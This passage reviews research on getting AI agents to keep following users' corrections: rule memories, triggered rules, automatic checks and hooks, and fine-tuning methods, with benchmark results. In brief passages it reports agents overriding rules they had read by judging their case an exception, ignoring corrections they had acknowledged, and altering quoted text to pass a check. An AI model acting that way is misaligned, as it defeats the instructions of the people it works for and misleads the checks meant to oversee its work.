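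A language model then turns each group into a command marked "RULE". It must keep conditions such as "in client reports", which are easily lost when a model summarizes a conversation. It removes remarks unrelated to the correction.

Next, the model ties the rule to a trigger. It looks for the point in the recorded session where knowing the rule would have prevented the mistake. If the agent called a tool with the wrong settings, for example, the trigger is the step just before that call. When an agent's later work resembles the trigger, the software retrieves the rule. As in the system by Gao and colleagues, the search compares one situation with another.

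The software also merges duplicate rules and replaces a person's old rule when they give a new one. If two people disagree, such as when the consultant wants currency codes and a colleague wants symbols, the software keeps both rules and chooses between them each time. If one of the two is giving the agent the task, the software inserts that person's rule. Otherwise, it inserts the rule with more corrections behind it, or neither rule if they are tied.

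Rules reach the agent in two stages. At the start of a session, the software inserts the format rules and any others whose triggers match the request. It presents them as an earlier exchange between the user and the agent, though none took place. Between tool calls, it searches again, using everything the agent has done and found so far, and adds newly triggered rules to the system prompt. The rule about low cash could therefore arrive just after the agent has opened the accounts. The planning software that Aha and colleagues built for the military also delivered lessons during the task, but it relied on conditions that people wrote into each lesson.

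Decision Context learns from tool calls as well as from users. A language model reads the record of those calls, but not the conversation, and writes rules about repeated failures. If a tool keeps failing until the agent changes a setting, the model can write a rule to use that setting from the start.

### From 55 to 95 percent compliance

To test the system, Vahdat and Vaezipoor built DC-Bench, a set of 71 scenarios for a financial analyst agent and a customer support agent. In each scenario, they correct the agent's work on one company, then test the agent on another company in a new session. The tools return fixed results, so every memory system receives the same evidence, and each scenario begins with an empty store.

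A language model graded each output against three to eight weighted requirements, and a program checked simple facts, such as whether the agent had called a forbidden tool. Compliance on this benchmark is the share of the requirements' total weight that the agent satisfied, averaged over five runs of each scenario and then over all scenarios, so it is not quite the same as how often an agent followed a correction.

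Vahdat and Vaezipoor compared five systems of their own, each more complex than the last, with an agent that had no memory and with several existing systems:

| System | What the agent receives | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | Nothing from earlier sessions | 10% |
| Mem0 | Facts extracted from earlier sessions | 12% |
| Zep | Facts from a network with dates | 15% |
| Plain retrieval | Raw pieces of earlier sessions, chosen by rank fusion | 55% |
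| Annotated retrieval | Pieces with labels that mark corrections | 63% |
| Graph | Corrections linked to people, subjects and evidence | 70% |
| Graph with self-assessment | The same, plus rules learned from failed tool calls | 82% |
| Full system | Commands with triggers, also inserted between tool calls | 95% |

Two systems that learn procedures from past sessions, AWM and Memp, scored 34 and 49 percent.

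Mem0 and Zep did badly mainly because they gave the agent so little text. Mem0 inserted an average of 25 tokens per request and Zep only 4, hardly enough for one rule. Their scores are therefore weak evidence of whether agents apply the corrections they receive. Both systems were built to remember facts, and Vahdat and Vaezipoor acknowledge that other settings might improve their results.

The full system inserted only 159 tokens per request, compared with about 1,700 for plain retrieval, so its advantage didn't come from adding more text. Compiling the rules used about 25,000 tokens per scenario, but later sessions saved enough tokens to offset this after about four runs.

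Ten of the scenarios tested lessons that no user had stated and that the agent could learn only from its own failed tool calls. Excluding them shows more clearly how the systems handled corrections. Based on the published averages, plain retrieval then scores about 62 percent, the graph 81, the graph with self-assessment 83 and the full system 96. Learning from failures accounts for almost none of the improvement on users' corrections. After the graph, the largest gain came with the last step, from 83 to 96 percent.

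The number of stored corrections also mattered. Plain retrieval scored 100 percent in several formatting scenarios, where the store held little else, but zero in the scenarios with 50 and 100 corrections. The full system scored 100 percent in both of those. A user who tests a rule store with two or three corrections may therefore overestimate how well it works.

Vahdat and Vaezipoor also tried adding a one-sentence reason to each rule, such as "Put the currency code next to every amount, because clients use different currencies." On every model they tested, this either made no difference or slightly lowered compliance. They think a model that knows the reason judges for itself whether the rule makes sense and sometimes overrides it. This would fit Lee and colleagues' observation that, among agents that broke rules they had read, some argued that their case was an exception. A store could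 still keep the reasons and show them only to the people who maintain it.

### How much the 95 percent figure proves

The same team built the benchmark, the five systems and the grading lists, and adapted AWM and Memp for the comparison. However scrupulous they were, they wrote the scenarios knowing which problems their software could solve. They also supplied the corrections themselves, whereas customers or colleagues in the middle of their work may be less clear about what they want.

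The stages change several things at once. The last one adds compiled commands, triggers, rules for conflicts and insertion between tool calls, so the results can't show which of these mattered. If most of the gain came from the wording of the commands, a developer could get it by rewriting the entries in an existing store, whereas a gain from the triggers would require a different kind of search. Testing compiled commands with the old search would help separate the two effects.

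Two of the nine categories also have only three scenarios each, so an increase from 67 to 100 percent in either one means one more scenario succeeded. The full system did well overall but scored zero in two of the 71 scenarios.

The overall result probably holds beyond Claude Opus 4.7, the model used in the main tests, because the full system scored between 93 and 97 percent on five other models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The 40-point difference from plain retrieval is also too large for uneven grading to explain. It remains uncertain how the system would perform on corrections its authors didn't write, in a store that has grown for months.

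### Do simpler stores find the correction?

Li and colleagues tested several existing memory systems over a longer period. They created four simulated users with personalities based on characters from the television series *The Big Bang Theory* and *The Office*, and changed the names so that the models wouldn't recognize them. Each user worked with an agent for 99 sessions, representing four months of work and private life. The users had preferences about how the agent should behave, such as how much it should explain or whether it should ask before acting. They never stated these preferences, but complained about or approved of what the agent did.

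The agent then faced new tasks in which it had to choose a setting for each preference. Choosing at random would have been right 45.2 percent of the time. Averaged over four models, the agents chose correctly 49.6 percent of the time without memory, 50.0 percent with either Mem0 or the similar system MemOS, and 49.9 percent with plain embedding search. Only a memory file that the agent read in full clearly helped, raising the average to 59.2 percent. The 95 percent interval for this gain is about 4 to 16 points.

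The difference matches what the agents received. In sampled cases, the memory file contained an applicable preference 54 percent of the time, while the three stores supplied one about 2 percent of the time. The stores mostly returned the content of earlier sessions, such as which tasks the agent had done and for whom.

In one case, an agent had sent a user a reminder without being asked, and the user objected. Later, the agent had to decide how readily to contact this user unprompted. The plain embedding search found the old reminder but not the objection. Mem0 and MemOS returned other events, although both had stored the objection. With all three, the agent wrongly chose to contact the user often. It chose correctly when it used the memory file, which showed it the objection.

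These results count against the prediction that a rule store would work better than a long memory file. A store works better only if it selects the right entries, as MemPrompt did with simple questions about words. Here, the software searched with the user's latest message, which seldom resembled an old complaint. None of the three stores compiled commands or tied them to triggers, so the study doesn't show how a system like Decision Context would have performed.

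In *MemoryBench*, Ai, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave a small model simulated feedback on tasks from 11 datasets, including legal and academic writing, and then tested it on new tasks. None of the three memory systems, including Mem0, consistently did better than plain retrieval of the raw feedback and task material. As a possible explanation, they argue that some of these systems treat everything they store as a fact. For example, a system might record that a user found a summary too long without telling the agent to write shorter ones.

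The memory systems did outperform a plain keyword search on one of the 11 datasets, LoCoMo. It tests whether a system can answer questions about long earlier conversations, the kind of task the memory systems' developers had tested them on. A high LoCoMo score is a poor guide to how well a system will apply corrections in later sessions.

### Acting on what the search finds

Even a perfect search wouldn't ensure that an agent applies the corrections it retrieves, a problem Zhou and colleagues call the access–compliance gap. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) points out that a memory may state a valid constraint, but the agent still has to turn it into the right action.

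Vahdat and Vaezipoor indirectly measured whether agents apply the corrections they retrieve. In 54 of their scenarios, they left the original conversation in the agent's context so it didn't need to search, and compliance was 69 percent. Adding the compiled rules raised it to 90 percent. Some of this gain came from scenarios in which no user had stated the lesson, and compliance in those was zero with the conversation alone. They suspect that a correction is easiest to follow while the faulty output is still next to it, and that words such as "RULE" attract a model's attention because training rewards following instructions. They haven't tested either explanation.

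*MemoryArena* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies tasks in which each session depends on earlier ones. In one group, the agent plans a trip for several people who join one after another. One traveler wants a breakfast with a better rating than another traveler's lunch and a price within 10 percent of it. In another group, the agent buys products that have to work together. An agent with a keyword search bought an unsuitable television mount because the search hadn't returned that the soundbar it bought earlier was compact. An agent with the full history chose a suitable mount.

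He et al. report that current memory systems score close to the maximum on recall tests such as LoCoMo. On their 701 tasks, however, none of the 13 setups they tried solved more than 20 percent on average, and none completed a single group trip. They then gave an agent the correct results of all earlier steps and a short summary of how to obtain them. The agent still failed most of the tasks, although its success rate rose from 0 to 5 percent on travel, from 6 to 11 percent on web searches and from 26 to 42 percent on mathematics.

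Many of these failures have little to do with ignoring stored information. A travel plan in MemoryArena has 30 slots, and one bad choice fails the whole plan. With its full history in context, Claude Sonnet 4.6 satisfied 89 percent of the travelers' constraints but completed no trip. Weak models can score too low for the test to show whether one kind of memory is better than another. In *Harness the Memory* (2026), a small model satisfied between 2.6 and 4.0 percent of the travel constraints whatever memory it used. MemoryArena is good evidence that recall scores don't predict success at long tasks, but weaker evidence about whether an agent will apply a single correction.

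Li and colleagues came closer to measuring compliance on its own. In one condition, they told the agent exactly which setting the user wanted and what it meant. The agents then chose the right setting in at least 96 percent of cases for every user and model. When they had chosen correctly, their behavior was satisfactory in 95 percent of cases for 25 of the 30 settings and in 60 percent for the other five.

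Three of those five settings required the agent to say less than it normally would, by being terse, offering few alternatives or leaving out its reasoning. The other two required it to ask the user for missing information instead of guessing. One agent correctly chose to leave out its reasoning, but then wrote a section headed "Why that day:" with three reasons.

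## What do automatic checks add to a written rule?

Agents often break rules in their context, and an automatic check can catch some of these violations before the user sees the work. The benefit depends on the task. When Zhou and colleagues added checks to written rules, the violation rate fell by about 16 percentage points on one benchmark. On another, where the written rules had already prevented most violations, it fell by less than 2 points.

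### How large is the access–compliance gap?

Zhou and colleagues measured the gap by turning 19 of one user's 142 violated corrections into test tasks. Each task involved a preference the user had stated repeatedly, and an agent could attempt the task without seeing the original conversation. The researchers removed the preferences from the task descriptions and wrote 29 checks of whether the agent's replies or files respected them. Some checks covered cleaning up after the work, and others covered the agent's workflow or style.

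Six models attempted the tasks under five conditions. The stored memories and rules came from the other 123 cases.

| What the agent received | Average compliance |
|---|---|
| No rules | 31.6% |
| Up to five memories retrieved by Mem0 | 42.5% |
| Only the relevant rules, as text | 54.0% |
| All 29 rules, as text | 55.0% |
| The relevant rules with a stated scope, plus checks during the work | 70.1% |

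With all 29 rules in context, the agents satisfied only 55 percent of the checks. The access–compliance gap is the other 45 percent, where the agents had the rule but did not follow it. Mem0's result mixes this kind of failure with retrieval failure, because its search may not have returned the right memory.

Leaving out the irrelevant rules made no real difference, so the agents probably weren't failing because the right rule was lost in a long list. Some agents acknowledged the correction or repeated it in their plan, then didn't apply it in the finished work. Others recognized the preference but treated it as less important than completing the task.

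Even without rules, the agents satisfied 31.6 percent of the checks by habit or luck. The full list of rules therefore prevented about a third of the violations that would otherwise have occurred, and the checked rules prevented a little over half. But the checked rules also had an explicit scope and criteria, so some of their 16-point gain over plain text may come from clearer rules rather than from checking. The preferences also belonged to a single person, and another user's might be easier or harder to follow.

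### From the consultant's remark to a check

TellOnce, the system Zhou and colleagues built, turns corrections into rules and checks without changing the model's weights. When the consultant asks for currency codes in client reports, a language model first reads that message alone and decides whether it might contain a correction. If unsure, it answers yes, because a later step can still reject the message. In a second call, the model reads the recent conversation to work out what the consultant objected to. It must support its interpretation with exact quotations from the consultant's message, which makes it harder to invent a preference.

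The system then determines whether the correction should last and where it applies. "For this refactor only, add no dependencies" ends with the task, whereas "in this project, do not add new dependencies" becomes a project rule. The consultant's remark becomes a rule for all client reports. In a separate test on 192 instructions, TellOnce stored none of the 48 that applied to a single task and 113 of the 120 that were meant to last. Two model judges agreed that it had captured the behavior, scope and triggering condition correctly for 105 of those 120.

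Before adding a rule, TellOnce compares it with the rules in its library. If the new rule contradicts an existing one, such as a rule requiring currency symbols in client reports, the system revises the existing rule instead of storing both.

TellOnce then creates a check that specifies when the rule applies, at which stage to test it, what evidence the checker needs and what counts as a violation. It uses ordinary code only for rules that apply everywhere without conditions and set one of a few simple requirements, such as a word limit or a required field in a structured reply. The currency rule covers only client reports, so TellOnce would have a language model check it, although a programmer could write code to do so.

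A faulty check could do more harm than no check, so TellOnce tests each one on three to nine invented examples. For the currency rule, these might be a client report with "SGD 3.1 million" (compliant), the same report with "$3.1 million" (non-compliant), and an internal memo (the rule doesn't apply). A separate model call labels the examples without seeing the expected answers. If any label differs from the expected answer, or the check gets any example wrong, TellOnce revises the check and tries again, for up to three rounds. A rule that still has no working check stays in use as plain text if its meaning is clear. If its meaning is unclear, TellOnce neither shows it to the agent nor checks it.

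The next morning, when the consultant asks for the Singapore report, TellOnce selects the rules that seem to apply and shows them to the agent. It can check the agent's work before an action, after the agent produces a file, and before the agent replies. A rule against sending unapproved reports needs a check before the action, because nobody can unsend an e-mail. The currency rule suits a check after the agent produces the file. The checker reads the file, finds "$3.1 million" in the appendix and prompts the agent to correct it.

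TellOnce allows three such requests per user message, and the agent can appeal once. If the evidence is insufficient, the checker returns "unknown", which neither blocks the work nor counts as compliance. The system records any violation that remains after all three requests but doesn't stop it from reaching the consultant, so TellOnce is weaker than a true forcing function.

### Did the checks help on new tasks?

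Zhou and colleagues tested TellOnce with three simulated users, each with a fixed set of preferences. During a learning phase, the users could correct the agent once per question. The researchers then froze the stored rules and gave the agents new tasks without any further corrections. The new tasks comprised 474 questions from ClawArena, in which an agent works with a set of files that changes over time, and 415 travel-planning requests from MemoryArena. The strongest rival was PGMem, which stores what it learns about a user in a graph. The table gives the share of questions on which the agent violated at least one preference:

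| Model | Benchmark | No memory | Mem0 | PGMem | TellOnce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | ClawArena | 99.8% | 83.1% | 73.6% | 34.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | ClawArena | 100.0% | 93.0% | 81.5% | 39.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | ClawArena | 98.8% | 96.1% | 88.1% | 68.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | MemoryArena | 56.5% | 53.6% | 36.5% | 13.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | MemoryArena | 56.2% | 47.5% | 15.6% | 12.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | MemoryArena | 37.8% | 33.8% | 32.7% | 14.5% |

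TellOnce had the lowest rate in all six rows, but its lead ranged from 3 points with Sol on the travel tasks to 39 and 42 points with the two GPT models on ClawArena. The 3-point lead is smaller than the variation between the three simulated users, so it could easily be due to chance.

To find out which part of the system mattered, the researchers reran the tests with the same stored rules but without some of the later steps. Averaged over the three models, the violation rates were:

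| What the agent received | ClawArena | MemoryArena |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 99.5% | 50.2% |
| All learned rules as text | 66.5% | 17.3% |
| Only the relevant rules as text | 63.3% | 15.2% |
| Relevant rules with checks and revisions | 47.6% | 13.6% |

On both benchmarks, the largest improvement came from giving the agent clearly written rules, which lowered the rate by 33 points before the system selected or checked anything. Selecting the relevant rules lowered it by another 2 or 3 points. Checking lowered it by 16 points on ClawArena but barely lowered it on the travel tasks. For Claude Haiku 4.5 on ClawArena, the checks lowered the rate by 16 points, more than the 12.5 points from the full list of rules.

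On ClawArena, about three quarters of the improvement from checking was already present before the final revision of the agent's reply. So most of the improvement seems to come from checks during the work, when the agent can still change a file or choose a different action.

The checks made little difference to whether agents completed their tasks. TellOnce's task scores were within 1.6 points of the best other method on every benchmark and model, and usually slightly lower. In a further test on 49 programming tasks, where the stored feedback was about how to solve the task rather than about the user's preferences, the quality of the agents' first attempts rose by just under 2 points.

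The experiment may overstate TellOnce's advantage for several reasons. Simulated users are probably more consistent than real ones. Compared with records of five real people, the simulator was good at predicting when they would correct an agent, but it identified the preference behind the correction only 67 percent of the time. The systems also didn't have equal amounts of computation, and TellOnce makes extra model calls to select rules, check work and request revisions. A rival might have done better if it had used the same amount of computation to reread its own work.

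A more serious problem is that the same model, GPT-6 Luna, simulated the users, ran TellOnce's checks and scored the results. It scored without access to the checks' verdicts, but an agent that has revised its work to pass GPT-6 Luna's checks still has an advantage when GPT-6 Luna scores that work. Having people score a sample would show how large the advantage is.

### Hooks, permissions, linters and tests

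The consultant doesn't need a research system to check for currency codes. In Claude Code, a hook with a short script can do this. According to Anthropic's *Claude Code power user customization*, the most commonly used hook runs after the model has chosen a tool but before the tool does anything. It can approve the action, block it, change its details or ask the user. A hook for the currency rule could look like this in pseudocode:

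```
before the agent writes a file:
    if the file is not in the folder "client-reports":
        exit 0
    missing = amounts in the new text with "$" but no currency code
    if missing is empty:
        exit 0
    print "Add the currency code to these amounts:", missing
    exit 2
```

The numbers are exit codes, which a program returns when it ends. *Claude Code Hooks Explained* (Crosley, 2026) points out that 0 allows the action and 2 blocks it, but 1, the usual code for a failure, blocks nothing. If the script crashes and returns 1, the report goes through unchecked. The consultant should therefore test the hook with a report that is supposed to fail.

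This hook also has gaps. It misses "3.1 million dollars", and it would accept "CAD 3.1 million" in a report that should be in Singapore dollars, because it checks only that there is a currency code, not that the code is correct. If it runs only when the agent uses the file-writing tool, it won't check a report created with another command. Claude Code can also run a hook when the agent finishes, and that hook could check the whole report.

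A permission setting is simpler still, because it blocks a tool, a command or a location without examining any text. It would suit the rule "Never send a report to a client before a partner has approved it." The firm could deny the agent access to e-mail and have a person send the reports. The agent then couldn't e-mail a report, however the rule was worded and however hard someone pressed it to, but it couldn't send approved reports either.

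Programmers already have other tools that check work automatically. A linter inspects code for errors and departures from a style, and a test runs the code and compares the result with the expected one. A hook can start either of them and return any problems found to the agent. A correction such as "Use two spaces for indentation" may not need to be stored in the agent's memory if the project's linter enforces it.

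### Do such checks work in software projects?

*ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) automatically turned the instruction files of 12 software projects into 788 checks. These inspected the code, examined how parts of a project depended on each other, or intercepted forbidden commands. An agent then worked on 300 programming tasks. Its final code had no violations in 67.0 percent of the tasks when it had only the instruction file, and in 88.3 percent when the checks reported violations during the work and it could correct them.

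The comparison is biased toward the checked agent, because its compliance was graded with the same checks that guided it. If a check encoded a rule incorrectly, an agent that obeyed the check would still count as compliant. But the checked agent also solved more tasks according to the benchmark's own tests, 57.3 percent compared with 53.0. It took 29 percent longer per task on average.

All of the remaining violations concerned how the agent had written the code, and none involved a forbidden command or the project's structure. Blocking a command comes closest to a forcing function, so this result fits the pattern in hospitals.

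Sharma also tried a language model as a general critic, which compared each change with the whole instruction file and gave the agent written feedback. The share of tasks without violations fell to 50.3 percent, lower than with no feedback. TellOnce's judge is also a language model, but it receives the evidence and criteria for particular rules and gives a separate verdict on each. A language model may judge particular rules more reliably than a whole instruction file, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

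Another approach is to make the agent prove that it has followed a rule. In *ZORO*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) attached rules to the steps of the agent's plan and didn't let it move on until it had submitted evidence, such as code or a test result. Across nine programming tasks, agents followed 51 percent of the rules with an ordinary instruction file, 68 percent with the rules in the plan and 80 percent when they also had to supply proof. Two software engineers, not the system, graded the results. The full procedure used about four times as many tokens, and the researchers ran each task only once per condition.

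In the ClawArena tests by Zhou and colleagues, however, agents with Zoro violated preferences on at least 99 percent of questions, about as often as agents without memory. Zoro relies on attaching rules that developers have written for their projects to the steps of a plan, so it may be poorly suited to learning preferences from conversation.

### Which corrections can a program check?

An automatic check needs evidence that shows whether the agent followed a correction. For some corrections that evidence is in the finished file, for others it exists only while the agent is working, and for many it doesn't exist at all.

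| Correction | Suitable check |
|---|---|
| "Put the currency code next to every amount in client reports." | Code that reads the report |
| "Run the tests before you finish." | Code that reads the list of commands the agent ran |
| "Don't send a report without approval." | A permission setting, or a hook that looks for the approval |
| "Explain the important trade-offs when you recommend an option." | A language model that reads the reply |
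| "Think about the client's history before you choose a format." | None, because the report may look the same either way |

Voria and colleagues had a language model classify the possible instructions in a set of memory files, and it judged 44 percent to be concrete requirements whose results would be visible in the files. That is probably too high, because the share was only 28 percent in a sample that one of the researchers reviewed. The researchers obtained an acceptable checking program for 63 percent of the instructions that the model had put in this group.

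A hook can check whether an agent followed instructions that leave no trace in the files, such as running a linter, because it receives each command as the agent issues it. Such rules may gain the most from enforcement. In tests by Ma and colleagues, compliance with rules about the agent's procedure, such as asking before a destructive action, rose from 35 to 87 percent, while compliance with rules about the code rose from 59 to 75 percent. Ma and colleagues suggest that an agent can pick up many coding rules by imitating the existing code, which doesn't show the procedures its developers followed.

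For rules that require judgment, Anthropic offers hooks that use a Claude model to evaluate the condition. But even a model can't judge whether a rule was followed if it has no evidence to check. Zhou and colleagues gave TellOnce 31 clearly specified rules, of which 19 couldn't be judged reliably from what the checker could observe. The system correctly wrote no checks for those 19. For the other 12, it produced eight checks that passed all of their validation examples. Only about a quarter of the rules got a working check, so the agent would have to follow the rest from text alone.

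### False alarms and upkeep

A check can also flag correct work. Sharma had people review 384 of the violations that the checks had reported in existing code, and 83 percent were real while the rest were false alarms. One cause is that the system interprets instructions strictly. If an instruction file says to use the package manager pnpm, the system blocks other package managers everywhere, even if the developer meant the rule for only one folder.

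As agents get better at following rules, false alarms make up a larger share of a checker's objections. In a small test, TellOnce's model-based checker caught 23 of 24 violations and wrongly objected to 2 of 24 compliant pieces of work. At those rates, if it checked 100 reports and 50 violated the rule, it would catch about 48 violations and raise about 4 false alarms. If only 10 violated the rule, it would catch 9 or 10 and raise 7 or 8 false alarms, so almost half of its objections would be wrong.

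The harm from a false alarm depends on what the check does next. A warning wastes a little of the agent's time, but a block can stop correct work or push the agent into damaging it. If the Singapore report quotes a contract containing "$3.1 million", an agent may alter the quotation to satisfy the currency hook. Sharma's system lets only code-based checks block actions and treats a language model's objections as warnings. TellOnce lets a model's judgment hold up a reply, but it limits revisions and allows appeals so that a mistaken check doesn't trap the agent forever.

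Someone also has to update each check when its rule changes. If the consultant edits the memory file to say that reports should state the currency once at the top, the old hook will still require a currency code next to every amount. The agent receives two contradictory corrections, and the outdated one can block its work. TellOnce and ContextCov reduce this problem by linking each check to the rule it came from and updating them together. A handwritten hook lacks this link unless its author adds one.

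A check in TellOnce also depends on the system selecting the right rule. The system found 93 percent of the rules that applied when the library held 47 rules, but only 80 percent when it held 497. If the system misses a rule, the agent doesn't see it and the system doesn't check it. A hook avoids this problem because it runs every time, whatever the library contains.

### Why did selection matter so little here?

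Decision Context, the system by Vahdat and Vaezipoor, reached 95 percent compliance on its makers' benchmark without checking the finished work. Its developers attribute the result mainly to inserting short commands at the right moment. In the TellOnce experiments, choosing the right rules for a task hardly helped and checking sometimes helped a lot. The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to, partly because the benchmarks count differently. On ClawArena, one broken preference makes the whole question a violation. If five preferences apply and an agent follows each of them 90 percent of the time, independently, it will violate at least one on 41 percent of questions:

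1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41

Vahdat and Vaezipoor would give the same agent credit for everything it did right.

Decision Context and TellOnce also compared selection with different alternatives. The simpler versions of Decision Context searched pieces of old conversations, where a correction could be hard to find and interpret. The simplest version of TellOnce already gave the agent a list of clearly written rules. When the whole list fits in the context window, selection can help only by removing distractions, and the diagnostic with 29 rules suggests that these do little harm. Selection should matter more in a store with thousands of entries.

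The two studies largely agree that corrections work better as commands than as remembered facts. Averaged over the three models on ClawArena, agents violated preferences on 91 percent of questions when given Mem0's memories and on 67 percent when given TellOnce's rules as plain text. Some of that difference probably comes from corrections that Mem0 failed to store or retrieve, but it is consistent with the advantage of commands in Decision Context.

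How much the wording matters also depends on the model. *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (2026) tested four ways of writing a single rule, which required a marker comment in every Python function the agent added or changed. Compliance ranged from 17 to 72 percent across the four versions with Claude Sonnet 5, but only from 64 to 78 percent with Claude Opus 5. A developer who finds the best wording for one model may therefore have to repeat the work for the next.

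Checks may work partly because of their timing. When a check fails, the agent receives the rule again just after breaking it, with the faulty text still in its context. Vahdat and Vaezipoor suspect that a correction is easiest to follow in that situation. The check may therefore help partly by reminding the agent of the rule and partly by telling it that it has made a mistake. A developer could separate the two effects by repeating the currency rule after each section of a report without saying whether any codes are missing. If that reduced violations as much as the check does, the firm could skip the judging and save most of the cost.

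## Can corrections be trained into a model's weights?

Developers can train a correction into a model's weights so that the model follows it without reading a rule, but it is hard to limit where the model applies it. A model trained to put currency codes in client reports may also put them in memos and quotations, because the training examples don't show where the rule stops applying. Training can also weaken other skills, and trained habits are hard to remove. A correction that thousands of people share may justify training, but one person's correction usually belongs in a written rule.

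### From a correction to training examples

Suppose the agent's Singapore report says "$3.1 million" and the consultant changes it to "SGD 3.1 million". The firm now has the request, the agent's draft and the corrected report. It can train the model to write the corrected report (supervised fine-tuning) or to prefer the corrected report to the draft (preference training).

Supervised fine-tuning lowers a number called the loss:

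L_SFT(θ) = −(1/n) Σᵢ log π_θ(y′ᵢ | xᵢ)

θ is the model's weights and n is the number of examples. In example i, xᵢ is the request with everything else in the context window, and y′ᵢ is the corrected output. π_θ(y′ᵢ | xᵢ) is the probability that the model would write exactly y′ᵢ in response to xᵢ, log is the natural logarithm, and Σᵢ sums over the n examples. A model writes one token at a time, so the log-probability of a report is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. If the model assigns a 10 percent probability to "SGD" where it belongs, that token adds 2.30 to the report's loss, compared with 0.11 at 90 percent.

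The loss covers every token in the report, so if the consultant fixed the currency codes but left a clumsy paragraph alone, the model learns to write the clumsy paragraph too. The model also never sees the draft that contained the errors. GitHub says it added reinforcement learning when it trained a model to suggest code edits partly for this reason, since supervised examples show what a good edit is but can't explicitly teach what makes an edit bad.

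Preference training uses both versions. A common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), has this loss:

L_DPO(θ) = −(1/n) Σᵢ log σ( β log [π_θ(y′ᵢ | xᵢ) / π_ref(y′ᵢ | xᵢ)] − β log [π_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ) / π_ref(yᵢ | xᵢ)] )

The new symbols are yᵢ, the agent's original draft; π_ref, the model before training; β, a positive number that the developer chooses, with larger values keeping the model closer to its old behavior; and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Before training, both ratios are 1, so the loss for each pair is −log 0.5 ≈ 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the corrected report and halves that of the draft, and β is 1, the loss falls to −log 0.8 ≈ 0.22. The text that the two versions share largely cancels out, so training concentrates on what the consultant changed. But because the loss depends only on how the two ratios compare, it can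 fall even when the corrected report becomes less likely, as long as the draft's probability drops by a larger factor.

Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, compared the two methods on the same kinds of summaries and e-mails that Gao and colleagues had used to test stored descriptions of users' edits. They collected 20,000 edited summaries and 10,000 edited e-mails from a simulated user, trained a small Llama model on them, and counted how much the user still had to edit in 200 new documents. In one version of the training data the user fixed everything, and in the other only some of the faults. The table gives the number of edits divided by the length of the draft:

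| Training | Summaries, full edits | Summaries, partial edits | E-mails, full edits | E-mails, partial edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Corrected outputs | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preferred pairs | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both losses together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

Training on corrected summaries worked when the user had fixed everything but hardly worked when the user had fixed only part, as expected from the formula. Preference training worked better with partial edits, but in one case it left the user with more work than no training did. Models trained this way also tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, and the researchers had to trim the repetitions. Combining the losses worked far better for summaries but no better than preference training for e-mails. Each figure averages only three runs, so the smaller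 differences mean little.

One person can't easily supply 10,000 examples. A consultant who corrects ten documents a day would need 1,000 working days, or about four years, while a firm with 100 such consultants would need two weeks.

### Low-rank adapters

If a company trained all of a model's weights for each customer, it would end up with a full copy of the model for each one. Most developers avoid this by training a low-rank adapter, a small set of extra weights, while keeping the original weights fixed.

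Most of a model's weights sit in large tables of numbers called matrices. A matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has 4,096 × 4,096 ≈ 16.8 million weights. A rank-8 adapter adds to W the product of two thin matrices, B with 4,096 rows and 8 columns and A with 8 rows and 4,096 columns:

W′ = W + BA

The product BA has the same size as W, but the developer trains and stores only B and A, which together have 2 × 8 × 4,096 = 65,536 weights, or one for every 256 in W. However, BA can change W in only a limited number of independent directions, eight in this case. If a model had 200 matrices of this size, an adapter for all of them would have 13.1 million weights and take up about 26 megabytes at two bytes per weight, compared with 6.7 gigabytes for the matrices themselves. Training still requires running the full model, so an adapter saves more storage than computation.

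Because the original weights don't change, a firm can keep one adapter per department, per user or even per correction, and switch any of them off by not loading it. Separate adapters may also work together. In *RLVF* (2024), Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues trained a rank-64 adapter for each of 20 pieces of written feedback, then added them together in ten pairs. The combined models followed both pieces of feedback almost as well as the separate models had followed one. A rule store might hold a hundred corrections, though, and adding that many adapters together may not work as well.

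### Training a model to act as if it had read the rule

The consultant has stated a rule, but the firm may have no corrected reports to train on. In context distillation, the model uses the rule to generate the training examples. A developer puts "Put the currency code next to every amount in client reports" in the prompt, has the model draft many reports, and then trains the model to write those same reports without the rule in the prompt.

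Training examples written by the model also contain its mistakes. If the model leaves out a third of the currency codes even with the rule in its prompt, a third will be missing from the examples. A firm that has already written a hook to check for the codes could use it to discard the faulty reports before training, which would make the examples better than the model's usual work.

Newer versions of the method let the model learn from its own drafts. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues used one model as both student and teacher. The student sees only the task, while the teacher also has a worked example in its prompt. The student writes an answer, and at each token of that answer, training moves the student's next-token probabilities closer to the teacher's. On a set of tasks that required choosing the right software tool, the model before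 this training solved 42 percent without a worked example and 100 percent with one.

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, applied the same idea to users' replies. Their software asks how likely each token of the model's answer would have been had the model already known what the user would say next:

Aₜ = log [π_θ(yₜ | x, o, y₍<t₎) / π_θ(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎)]

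Here x is the conversation so far, yₜ is token t of the model's answer, y₍<t₎ stands for the tokens before it, and o is the user's next message. Training raises a token's probability when Aₜ is positive and lowers it when Aₜ is negative. If the consultant's remark about currency codes would lower the probability of a bare "$" from 0.8 to 0.2, then Aₜ = log 0.25 ≈ −1.39, and the model becomes less likely to write a bare "$" next time. When the user's next message is unrelated to the answer, Aₜ stays close to zero for each token and the model barely changes.

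Training a model to suit one user takes far fewer examples. Kleine Buening and colleagues trained a model on exchanges with a simulated user who liked concise, casual answers for beginners. A judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's more than 85 percent of the time after 50 exchanges, and more than 95 percent after 200. The trained model did as well as the original model did with a full description of the user in its prompt, and sometimes better. When the user's preferences reversed after 250 exchanges, the model adapted to the new ones. A second model learned three compatible preferences in turn, over 500 exchanges each, and kept the earlier ones.

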